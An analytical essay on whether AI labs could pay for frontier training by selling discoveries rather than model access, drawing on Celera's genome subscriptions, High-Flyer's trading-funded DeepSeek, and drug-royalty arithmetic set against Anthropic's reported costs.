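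By September 2002 Celera's shares were worth about $9, judging from the market value and share count in Applera's *Annual Report* (2002). Technology and biotech shares had also crashed, so free data can't explain the whole fall. But at that price investors valued Celera at about $640 million, less than the $889 million it had held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so they evidently expected it to lose some of that money.

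### Subscriptions against costs

Celera's revenue grew quickly at first, but it never came close to covering the company's costs.

| Year to June | Online data business | Total revenue | Research and development | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | under $43 million | $43 million | $149 million | $93 million |
| 2001 | $48 million | $89 million | $165 million | $186 million |
| 2002 | $73 million | $121 million | $133 million | $212 million |
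| 2003 (company forecast) | $75–80 million | $85–95 million | $130–140 million | – |
| 2004 | under $60 million | $60 million | $101 million | $58 million |
| 2005 | under $31 million | $31 million | $104 million | $77 million |

The Scientist's *Dueling Databases* says Celera made hundreds of millions of dollars from its data. The table suggests a total of roughly $200 million to $330 million. By June 2002, the company had lost $577 million. Some of that came from acquisitions and early drug research, so the data business alone lost less.

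The subscriptions were probably profitable once the sequencing was done, because serving another customer cost little. In April 2002 Applied Biosystems, another part of Applera, took over marketing Celera's database. It promised to make up the difference if its changes to the product caused Celera's existing contracts to earn less than $62.5 million over four years. Both sides presumably thought the contracts could earn that much, but it was a poor return for a business that had raised a billion dollars from investors.

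Applied Biosystems, which was part of Applera along with Celera, did much better out of the race. It sold sequencing machines to both Celera and the public laboratories. In the year to June 2001 it took in $725 million from DNA sequencing products, fifteen times what Celera earned from its online data, and made an overall profit of $212 million, while Celera lost money. This is an awkward precedent for an AI lab that wants to stop selling access to its models, the equivalent of the sequencing machines, and sell discoveries instead.

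### From data to drugs

Celera began moving into drug discovery in the year to June 2001, and in November 2001 it bought Axys, a company that designed small-molecule drugs. Venter resigned as president in January 2002. In June Celera cut jobs in sequencing and its online business to concentrate on drugs.

After that month, Celera stopped signing up new subscribers. It kept the income from existing contracts and would receive a royalty of up to 5% on some of Applied Biosystems' new sales, according to Applera's *Annual Report* (2003). Start Up's *At Celera, the Swagger is Gone* called Celera's original business "merely a residual income source".

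Some of Celera's contracts also entitled it to milestone payments or royalties on products its subscribers developed, much like the royalties Altman proposed for OpenAI. Celera told investors that these contract payments were unlikely to bring in significant revenue.

Celera closed the subscription service in mid-2005 and gave 30 billion letters of human, mouse and rat DNA to the public database GenBank. It held back some newer data it was using to develop diagnostic tests, according to GRAIN's *Celera to quit selling genome information*. Open Access News (2005) reports that a spokesman called the decision "pure cost-benefit analysis", because subscriptions no longer justified the cost of running the service. Francis Collins, who led the public project, told The Scientist he would be surprised if any company planned a business around subscriptions to such early-stage information.

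The drug business didn't last much longer. In January 2006 Celera took full ownership of a diagnostics venture it had shared with Applied Biosystems, and said it would find partners or buyers for its small-molecule drugs, according to analytica-world's *Celera Genomics Acquires Full Ownership of Celera Diagnostics Joint Venture* (2006). Pharmacyclics, a small Californian company, bought several of the drug programmes that year for $2 million in cash, some shares, and the promise of milestone payments and royalties. Celera separated from Applera in 2008, and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics bought it in 2011 for about $344 million, net of the cash Celera held.

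One of the programmes Pharmacyclics bought produced ibrutinib, which became one of the world's best-selling cancer drugs. In 2013 Quest sold its royalty on ibrutinib to Royalty Pharma for $485 million. That was more than Celera's subscriptions had ever brought in, but the sale came too late to benefit Celera's own shareholders.

### Human Genome Sciences

Human Genome Sciences, founded in 1992, sold gene information before a free version was available. It had the commercial rights to gene fragments that Venter, then at a non-profit institute, was sequencing. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to the data and a stake in the company. That was more than Celera later earned from its online data in any year, although part of the money was for shares.

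A free alternative soon appeared here too. In 1994 the American drug company Merck began paying Washington University in St Louis to sequence similar fragments and publish them, so that no rival could control access to them.

Human Genome Sciences spent most of the next two decades developing drugs. Its researchers used the gene data to find a protein involved in lupus, and Benlysta, a drug that blocks it, won US approval in 2011. The following year GlaxoSmithKline, the successor to SmithKline Beecham, bought the company for about $3.6 billion. The early sale of information helped pay for the search, but most of the value came from a drug that took well over a decade to develop.

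### What happened to research on Celera's genes

Celera's terms also affected research by people who never became customers. The economist Williams studied 1,682 genes (about 6% of all known human genes) that were available only from Celera for up to two years. She counted the scientific papers linking each gene to a disease or other trait, and checked whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on it by 2009.

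She first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project had sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a test, as were 5.4% of the others.

That comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had deliberately targeted some genes already known to matter in medicine. Williams therefore adjusted for each gene's location in the genome and how much scientists had published about it before 2001, which narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. She puts the overall reduction in research and products at 20% to 30%, although her adjusted estimates range from 12% for papers to 35% for tentative links between a gene and a trait.

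Williams then followed the same genes over time and found that papers about them increased as soon as they became free. Finally, she compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with 635 that it released in 2003. This is her most convincing comparison, because earlier research on the genes did not predict which group they were in. The later group caught up in papers published per year, but knowledge of what those genes did still lagged at the end of the decade. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of about a year's research for each extra year under Celera's terms.

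A company with an idea for a test would have had to explain it to Celera before they could agree on a price. Celera was developing its own tests, so Arrow's disclosure problem applied to the customer as well. Universities were also unsure about the rules. One scientist told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

The unadjusted gap amounts to about 1,400 missing papers and 40 missing tests. Some of that work was probably not lost, because researchers may have studied other genes instead. The study also leaves out a possible benefit of the race: many observers credited Celera with pushing the public project to speed up. The genes in the last comparison spent a combined 2,300 years or so under Celera's terms, counting one year for each gene released in 2002 and two for each released in 2003. If competition from Celera made just 5,000 other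 genes available a year earlier, science may well have gained more than it lost.

Still, Williams's results suggest that society's loss from selling a discovery can be much larger than the fees customers pay, because some useful work never happens. She points to a lump-sum reward as a possible alternative. A government or foundation could similarly pay an AI lab once for its findings and publish them for everyone.

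### How far this applies to AI labs

AI labs face the same danger from free publication, because several have similar models and can make the same discoveries. A lab might offer drug companies the name of a gene that drives a disease for $5 million, and a rival might post it online the next morning. A rival that earns its money from model access loses little by giving findings away and gains publicity, as DeepMind did with its list of crystals.

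An AI lab's customers would also be less certain of their head start than Celera's, who knew they were getting about two years. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else will publish a finding, the average head start is ten months. At $1 million a month, that is worth about $10 million, but the customer might get only a few weeks. It would probably ask for a lower price, or for a refund if the finding came out early.

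The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. There was only one human genome to sequence, and after 2003 Celera could not get ahead on it again. A model can keep producing new findings, so a lab that stayed six months ahead of its rivals could keep selling six-month head starts. But the lab would have to keep paying for better models, whereas Celera could cut its sequencing spending once its draft was finished.

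Sequencing also has one right answer, so two competent projects were bound to produce nearly the same data. Two labs looking for a drug that blocks the same protein will probably design different molecules, and each can patent its own. Free publication therefore threatens a lab selling facts, such as disease genes or markers in the blood, more than one selling molecules. The gene for the protein that ibrutinib blocks was public knowledge years before Celera's chemists made the drug, but the royalty on the drug still sold for $485 million.

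## High-Flyer and DeepSeek: paying for AI research with trading profits

Celera's customers paid for a head start on information that would soon be free, while a trading firm uses its head start itself. Its model predicts a price, and the firm buys or sells before the rest of the market catches up, so it can earn money without selling the model or showing it to outsiders. According to 虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), in 1969 the mathematician Edward Thorp set up the first fund to trade with computer models, so trading firms have earned money this way for more than half a century.

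The Chinese fund High-Flyer used its trading profits to found the AI lab DeepSeek in 2023 and support it for three years. By 2026 DeepSeek's computers cost more than the fund was likely to earn, and the lab turned to outside investors.

### From prediction to profit

Suppose a model predicts on Monday that a share priced at $100 will reach $100.50 by Tuesday evening. The firm buys 10,000 shares, sells them a day later, and makes $5,000 before costs if the prediction is right. The model will often be wrong, but if it is right slightly more than half the time, the firm can make money fairly steadily over thousands of trades.

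The firm needs no patent, because it sells no product that a rival could take apart. It has no customer to convince, so Arrow's disclosure problem doesn't arise. Regulators license trading firms and restrict how they trade, but they don't have to approve each prediction as they would a drug. The firm profits within days, though finding predictions that work takes longer. According to 虎嗅网, James Simons, founder of the American firm Renaissance Technologies, struggled for about a decade before he found a reliable strategy.

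Publishing a prediction destroys its value. If everyone knew on Monday that the share would rise to $100.50, they would bid it up to about that price immediately. Publishing the method behind the prediction has a similar effect. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns in American share returns that researchers had described in journals. After publication, the patterns' returns were 58% lower than in the original studies. Nearly half of that drop had appeared before publication, which suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck. Readers trading on the patterns probably caused much of the rest.

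### High-Flyer's computers

In 2015, Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. The fund built a cluster of 1,100 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for about 200 million yuan. It then spent 1 billion yuan (about $155 million at the time) on a second cluster with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to 于's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with Liang.

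High-Flyer built the second cluster in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cluster cost about half as much as Nvidia's standard design, because it used a cheaper version of the chip with about 83% of the performance and connected the machines with 122 network switches instead of 1,320.

Liang told Yu that for purely quantitative investing "just a few cards would be enough", and that he had bought the rest of the GPUs mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do.

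In 2023 Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek as a separate company to work towards artificial general intelligence, and funded it from High-Flyer's research budget. He had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted products and a way to cash out sooner than he did. Trading profits let him hire researchers without promising anyone revenue.

### A very good year and a bad one

High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) in January 2026, and its funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom*. Li Minghong, a Shanghai investment director, estimated that this brought the firm more than $700 million, assuming it charges 1% of assets a year plus 20% of profits.

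His estimate is easy to check. If the funds ended 2025 at 70 billion yuan and nobody added or withdrew money, they began the year at about 45 billion and gained 25 billion. A fifth of that gain is 5 billion yuan, and the 1% fee adds 0.7 billion, for a total of about $800 million.

The true figure could be much higher. High-Flyer closed to new money after passing 100 billion yuan in 2021, and outsiders believe much of the money it now manages is its own, according to 徐, in *从梁文锋到王琛*. The firm keeps all the gains on its own money, so if 20 billion of the 70 billion yuan belonged to it, its income for 2025 would be about $1.6 billion.

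Not all of that came from prediction. High-Flyer's funds hold shares and try to beat a stock index, so they rise and fall with the market. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese funds of this kind gained 45% on average in 2025, about 17 percentage points more than the index. If High-Flyer's indices rose as much as theirs, about half of its return came from the market's rise.

The market then fell. In July 2026 all nine High-Flyer funds with public results lost more than 20%, leaving eight down for the year, according to *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%！* (李, 2026). In mid-October six were down for the year, the worst by 8.08%, according to *下半年大幅回撤 量化巨头幻方旗下9只基金6只年内转亏* (中金在线, 2026).

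Funds normally charge a performance fee only on gains. If High-Flyer had no gains in a year, the 1% fee on 70 billion yuan would bring in only about $100 million, an eighth of the 2025 estimate, and the firm would also have to absorb any losses on its own money.

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek became famous partly for how little it seemed to spend. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of that went on the main stage of training, in which 2,048 chips ran for just under two months.

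The figure covers only that final training run. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out researchers' pay, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, although a cluster's owner also pays for it between runs. High-Flyer's 2021 cluster alone cost about 28 times the reported figure.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper about another language model, uses DeepSeek's number as an example of how labs report costs and describes work that such numbers leave out. At one stage, the developers ran the same training four times to choose a single setting, using 256 chips for 36 hours each time. At $2 per chip-hour, those four runs alone would cost about $74,000.

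DeepSeek's total spending is a better guide. 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, relays these figures from The Information and Bloomberg:

| Period | Spending on AI infrastructure | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.2 billion yuan | about 50 million yuan | 935 million yuan |
| January to July 2026 | 11 billion yuan | 475 million yuan | 715 million yuan |

Infrastructure here means rented servers and purchased chips. The 2026 loss is much smaller than the spending, presumably because accountants spread the cost of the chips over several years.

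High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025 were almost five times DeepSeek's infrastructure costs that year. At the 2026 rate, those costs would be about 19 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) a year, more than three times High-Flyer's 2025 fees but still far less than the leading US labs spend.

### Who pays now

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was export bans on advanced chips. By 2026, 虎嗅网 writes, High-Flyer's cash was no longer close to enough, and in June DeepSeek took outside money for the first time.

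DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (more than $7 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. The top outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Most of the outside money went into a partnership that Liang controls. Those investors have no vote in DeepSeek and must hold their shares for five years, which protects Liang from the commercial pressure he had wanted to avoid in 2023.

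The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a second round in October, with state-backed institutions among the investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the round valued the company at about $92 billion. If Liang put nothing into the second round, outsiders have supplied roughly $20 billion, or 25 times High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025.

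DeepSeek's own sales are also growing. By September its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, almost all of it from API access (张, *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*). Liang told investors that raising revenue was not a priority, and DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power to train new models.

### Secret trades, open models

High-Flyer keeps its trading models private and used the profits from them to fund DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its language models so that anyone can download and run them. This shows that a lab can work near the frontier for years without relying on revenue from access, but it doesn't show whether a lab could keep a frontier model secret.

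DeepSeek's models also didn't earn the money that paid for them. Liang told 于 that the models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer supported DeepSeek with income from another business, much as Alphabet supports Isomorphic.

### Why Medallion stays small

A lab might hope to earn more by trading with a frontier model. Renaissance's Medallion fund has the best trading record, with returns after fees of 70% in 1994, 98% in 2000 and 80% in 2008, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). At 40% a year, a fund that reinvested everything would turn $10 billion into $290 billion in a decade. Renaissance instead pays out the profits, keeping Medallion at around $10 billion. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the existing ones' money.

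It limits the fund because large trades move prices. Someone who wants to buy a few shares can get them at the current price, but someone who wants a million has to offer more to attract enough sellers. A common rule of thumb, which fits data from many markets, is

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(size of order ÷ daily trading volume).

Take a share that typically moves 2% a day, with $100 million changing hands daily. A model correctly predicts that it will rise by 0.5%. Ignoring the cost of selling again, the firm's profit depends on how much it buys:

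| Order | Price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.10% | $1,000 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | $3,000 |
| $2.8 million | 0.33% | $4,600 |
| $4 million | 0.40% | $4,000 |
| $6.25 million | 0.50% | nothing |
| $9 million | 0.60% | −$9,000 |

More money doesn't help beyond about $2.8 million. The firm has to find another share, and eventually it runs out of good predictions.

Renaissance's Medallion fund averaged 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, about what Anthropic took in every ten weeks in the first half of 2026. Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors. These funds hold shares for longer so that they can invest more money. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%, while the best known of these funds lost about a fifth.

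Other kinds of trading can earn more. Jane Street, a New York firm, had net trading revenue of $20.5 billion in 2024. But it makes much of its money by quoting prices at which other traders can buy and sell, which requires a lot of capital and thousands of staff as well as good models.

Funds' trades can also move prices against other funds. 金融界's *7月跌超20%！梁文峰旗下幻方量化大面积翻* (2026) attributes July's losses in China to funds that held the same shares and used models trained on the same public data. When prices fell, the funds hit similar loss limits and sold together, which pushed prices down further. The biggest funds hurt themselves most because they had the most to sell.

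### Would a better model earn more?

Under the square-root rule, better predictions pay off more than proportionally. If the model could find a share about to rise by 1% instead of 0.5%, the best order would be four times as large and earn twice as much per dollar, so the profit would be eight times as high. A frontier model might also predict slower changes, such as which companies will lose a market over the next two years. A firm could then spread its purchases over months, which would move the price less.

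China's funds offer some evidence that the ceiling can rise. In 2021, 100 billion yuan seemed to be more than one firm's strategies could handle. By July 2026, at least four firms were managing more than that, according to 徐, although rising share prices accounted for part of the growth.

But competitors' models improve too. Chinese funds designed to beat an index did so by an average of only 3.11% in the first half of 2026, compared with 16.75% in all of 2025. Trading profits come from other people's pricing mistakes, and several labs with similar models would quickly correct the same ones. A lab with a model far ahead of everyone else's could earn much more than Medallion, but only until the others caught up.

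### Are trading profits discoveries?

When the firm in the first example makes 50 cents a share, whoever sold on Monday misses out on the same 50 cents. Before costs, traders' gains and losses relative to the market add up to zero.

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished discovery, which is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is knowing early what everyone will soon learn. Foreknowledge can make its owner rich while adding little to society's wealth. Most short-term trading relies on foreknowledge, since a share that a firm correctly predicts will reach $100.50 on Tuesday would have reached that price anyway.

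Defenders of trading point out that it makes prices more accurate, which helps investors put money where it is most useful, and makes shares easier to buy and sell. But correcting a price one day sooner will rarely change what any company builds. A molecule that becomes a medicine benefits people other than its owner far more than such a correction does.

But trading can sometimes reward a real discovery. Hirshleifer pointed out that Eli Whitney, who made little from his patent on the cotton gin, could have speculated on the prices his invention would change. A lab whose model designed a cheap battery without lithium could bet against lithium miners and then publish the design. It would get paid within weeks, without a patent or a licensee, and anyone could make the battery.

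However valuable the battery was, the profit would depend on how many of the miners' shares the lab could sell before moving the price. A lab that also sold access to its model would have to convince customers that it wasn't trading on their secrets. If a drug company used the model to analyse a failed trial, the results would be on the lab's computers before investors knew about them, and trading on them would generally be illegal.

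## Whether discovery revenue could pay for frontier training

High-Flyer's profits could no longer fund DeepSeek once it was spending about $2.8 billion a year on computers. Anthropic spent twice that in the second quarter of 2026 alone. To fund frontier research with drug royalties, a lab would need to collect them on roughly a tenth of the world's spending on medicines. If it owned its drugs outright, about twenty big sellers might be enough, but it would have to pay for the trials and wait about ten years for the first sale.

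### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic made its accounts public in the prospectus for its share listing, which it filed on 26 October 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. The table's figures for 2025 come from Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*; those for the first half of 2026 come from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*; and those for the third quarter come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

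| Period | Revenue | Computing | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | over $8 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion (estimate) | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's profit margin before share-based pay and charitable donations fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its costs excluding those two items therefore rose from about $9.4 billion to $14.4 billion. Computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and if most of the increase was also for computing, the third-quarter computing bill was around $10 billion. Half of that, $5.0 billion, went on computers rented at short notice, which cost far more than computers reserved years ahead.

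Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor guide to what the company spends. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that most of the loss reflects the rising value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion in computing and brought in $16.3 billion, more than $5 for every dollar spent. A lab that dropped its customers would lose far more revenue than it saved on computing.

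Revenue from customers has also kept Anthropic from spending much of its investors' money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. By the end of September it could draw on $146.6 billion, including a credit line, and its November share offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all the proceeds should have gone to the company, since existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

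Anthropic will need revenue to cover the roughly $895 billion it has promised to spend over the next two decades, almost all of it on computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of the spending was non-cancellable.

In 2025, the latest year with full-year figures, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

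Income from access isn't guaranteed either. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so selling access has only recently become a good business.

### The bill for a lab without customers

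Without the cost of serving customers, Anthropic's computing would cost about $12 billion a year at the first-half rate. If research also took two-thirds of the computing in the third quarter, the figure would be about $27 billion a year at that quarter's rate. That may be too high, because Anthropic may have rented the short-notice computers mainly to meet customer demand, but neither figure includes researchers' pay. About $20 billion a year seems a fair estimate of what a lab like Anthropic would need to do only research.

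The lab would still have to run its model to look for discoveries, but so far that has cost little compared with training. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost roughly $10 million.

A single training run costs much less than $20 billion, but discovery revenue would also have to pay for the experiments that come before the final run. If a final run costs $1 billion, five drugs that each earn $200 million a year in royalties would cover one run every year, but not those experiments. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a minority of it went on the final runs of models it released. DeepSeek's $5.6 million run cost about 3% of what the company spent on infrastructure the following year.

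Anthropic's computing costs were also 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. The calculations below assume they stay at $20 billion a year, which makes the discovery business look more viable than it would if costs kept rising.

### A hundred drugs at once

Suppose the lab licenses its drug candidates to drug companies and lives on the royalties. If its yearly cost is C, the royalty rate is r and the average drug sells S a year, the number of drugs it needs on the market at any time is

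C ÷ (r × S).

With C = $20 billion, r = 10% and S = $2 billion, each drug earns the lab $200 million a year, so the lab needs 100 of them. Patents expire, so it has to keep replacing the drugs. If each drug has 12 years of protected sales, about 8 new ones must win approval every year. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, about 83 must enter trials every year.

The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so one lab's molecules would have to account for a sixth of them. Sales of the hundred drugs would total $200 billion a year, about a tenth of worldwide spending on medicines, which Anthropic's prospectus puts at $2 trillion.

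Sales of $2 billion would be high for an average drug. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that drugs in late-stage development at the twenty largest drug companies would average $510 million in sales in their best year. Royalty rates vary too. Roche agreed to pay Recursion a royalty in the middle to high single digits, in percent, while Sanofi's deal with Exscientia runs from high single digits to the mid-teens. The trade group BIO found that 7.9% of drugs entering human trials between 2011 and 2020 won approval. Novartis's chief executive hopes AI will raise the rate to 16%.

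With inputs from those ranges, the answer changes enormously:

| | Round numbers | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $20 billion | $27 billion | $12 billion |
| Royalty rate | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| Yearly sales per drug | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance of approval | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| **Drugs needed on the market** | **100** | **900** | **40** |
| **Approvals needed each year** | **8** | **75** | **3** |
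| **Candidates entering trials each year** | **83** | **about 940** | **21** |

The pessimistic case is impossible at present, since the lab would need more approvals than the FDA grants to all companies combined. The optimistic case is conceivable, since it requires three approvals a year, which would be a good record for one of the largest drug companies. But it assumes that the lab spends at Anthropic's first-half rate, gets the top royalty rate, doubles the usual odds of success, and picks drugs that sell four times as well as Deloitte's average.

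Sales matter more than anything else in the table, and they vary widely from drug to drug. Keytruda is on course to sell about $33 billion in 2026. A 10% royalty on a drug like that would pay about $3.3 billion a year, so six such drugs would roughly cover the $20 billion. But only a handful of drugs have ever sold on that scale, and nobody knows how to plan for one.

### Payments before approval

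Royalties are only part of what a licence pays. Suppose the lab licenses each candidate just before human trials, on the terms of the invented liver drug: $50 million upfront, $25 million at the first dose, $75 million when final trials begin and $250 million on approval. BIO's figures imply that about 15% of drugs entering trials reach the final phase. The average candidate then brings in

$50 million + $25 million + (15% × $75 million) + (10% × $250 million) ≈ $111 million

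before any royalties. The royalties add $240 million on average, which is a tenth of $200 million a year for 12 years. At $351 million per candidate, the lab needs to send 57 candidates into trials each year instead of 83.

That is a real improvement, but it assumes that drug companies would pay one lab $2.9 billion a year upfront for molecules no patient has taken. Isomorphic, with a Nobel Prize behind its technology, got $82.5 million upfront from its first two partners for work on several targets.

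### Owning the drugs

A lab that develops its own drugs keeps far more of the sales revenue than one that collects royalties. Suppose a drug has $2 billion in sales and costs $800 million to make and sell. The remaining $1.2 billion is six times the royalty.

But the lab has to pay for trials, including the ones that fail. The usual estimate of $2.6 billion per new drug comes from a 2016 study led by the economist Joseph DiMasi. Nearly half is the return that investors give up while their money is tied up in development. The rest is cash spending of about $1.4 billion, or roughly $2 billion at today's prices.

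In a steady state, a lab that wins one approval a year has 12 drugs on the market. They bring in 12 × $1.2 billion = $14.4 billion a year, or $12.4 billion after $2 billion in development costs. The lab therefore needs 1.6 approvals a year to cover its $20 billion. It would have about 19 drugs on the market and send 16 candidates into trials each year.

This looks much more achievable than a hundred licensed drugs, which helps explain why Isomorphic and Anthropic have both started internal programmes. But it depends even more on each drug selling well. If the average drug sells $500 million a year and leaves $300 million before development costs, the 12 drugs leave only $3.6 billion a year, and development costs more than half of that. The lab would then need 12 or 13 approvals a year and 150 drugs on the market.

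MSD's entire 2024 profit would not have covered a $20 billion research bill. The company, which is more than a century old and owns the world's best-selling cancer drug, sold $64 billion worth of medicines and other products that year and made a profit of about $17 billion after paying for its own research.

A single drug like Keytruda could pay for frontier training if the lab owned it outright and kept 60% of the sales. That possibility is the best financial argument for internal programmes, and Isomorphic's investors are making much the same bet.

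### Ten years of bills

So far the calculations describe a lab that already has drugs on the market. A new one would have to get there first.

Money that arrives later is worth less, because the recipient could have invested it in the meantime. At a 10% discount rate, $1 received in ten years is worth 1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ = $0.39 today. A drug that pays royalties of $200 million a year for 12 years brings in $2.4 billion in total, but on the day of approval those royalties are worth about $1.36 billion. Ten years earlier, when the molecule is about to enter trials, they are worth $525 million if success is certain, and about $53 million if the chance of success is one in ten.

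A lab that spends $20 billion a year and gets its first approvals after ten years will have spent $200 billion by then. With 8 approvals a year, its annual royalties would take another 12 years to match its annual costs, and the total shortfall would by then be about $310 billion before interest. Upfront payments and milestones would reduce this but wouldn't come close to eliminating it.

Anthropic's $146.6 billion at the end of September and its $81.3 billion share sale come to about $228 billion, enough to cover costs of $20 billion a year for 11 years. If those costs doubled every year, the money would run out in the fourth year. But Anthropic can't freely spend this money on an experiment with selling discoveries, because it owes so much of it to its computing suppliers. Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that its revenue must reach hundreds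 of billions of dollars a year to recoup those commitments. At a 10% royalty, even $200 billion a year would require a thousand drugs with $2 billion of sales each, and their combined sales would equal the whole world's spending on medicines.

So a lab that hoped to fund itself by selling discoveries would have to choose that plan before it signed contracts like Anthropic's. It would also have to raise money without the fast-growing sales that persuaded investors to put so much into Anthropic.

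### Selling royalties for cash

A lab that can't wait can sell its future royalties for a lump sum. Royalty Pharma is the largest buyer.

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a charity, made a sale of this kind in 2014. In the late 1990s it had started paying for a drug search at a company that became part of Vertex, and it put in about $150 million in return for royalties. After the first of the drugs reached the market, the foundation sold its royalties to Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion. It got back more than twenty times its money without ever owning a drug, but well over a decade after it started paying for the research.

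The price of a royalty depends partly on when the lab sells it. Once the drug is approved, a buyer who wants a 10% annual return could pay about $1.36 billion for the $200 million royalty described above, assuming the sales forecast is reliable. If the molecule is still about to enter trials, the buyer could pay $53 million for the same royalty, or about $27 million if they want 15% a year to make up for the uncertainty.

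Royalty Pharma mostly avoids such early bets. It buys royalties on drugs that are already on sale or have done well in trials and are now in the late stages. In 2025 it agreed to pay Revolution Medicines up to $1.25 billion for a royalty on a pancreatic cancer drug that had reached phase 3. Even then, it paid only $250 million upfront and made the rest depend on the drug's progress.

The market for royalties is also small compared with a frontier lab's costs. Royalty Pharma spent about $2.8 billion on all its deals in 2024. If it had spent all of that on one lab's royalties, the money would have covered seven weeks of that lab's research.

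To raise $20 billion a year from upfront payments alone, a lab would have to sell drug companies 250 untested molecules a year at the $80 million Exelixis paid Insilico, or 1,000 at the $20 million Menarini paid. Although any of these molecules could become a billion-dollar drug, most will fail and the rest will take ten years to develop. The prices are of the same order as the $53 million that the royalty calculation gives, so drug companies don't seem to be underpaying.

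### If more of the drugs worked

The estimates above all use success rates from before AI could do much to improve them. The phase 2 results so far don't show that AI has improved those rates, but there are too few results to rule it out.

In the royalty calculation, raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would cut the number of candidates the lab needs to send into trials from 83 to 42 a year, but the lab would still need 8 approvals a year and a hundred drugs on the market. For a lab with its own programmes, the benefit depends on how well the drugs sell. Halving development costs lowers the number of approvals it needs from 1.6 to 1.5 a year if each drug sells $2 billion, and from 12.5 to 7.7 if each sells $500 million. AI could therefore help most with drugs that have modest sales and are barely worth developing today.

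The larger effect would be on what buyers pay before trials. Doubling the chance of approval doubles the value of an untested molecule's royalties from $53 million to $105 million. If trials also took seven years instead of ten, the royalties would be worth about $140 million. With a 50% success rate and ten-year trials, they would be worth about $260 million, and 76 molecules a year would bring in $20 billion in cash. A lab that could convince buyers to expect a 50% success rate would have a business almost as large as Anthropic's was in early 2026.

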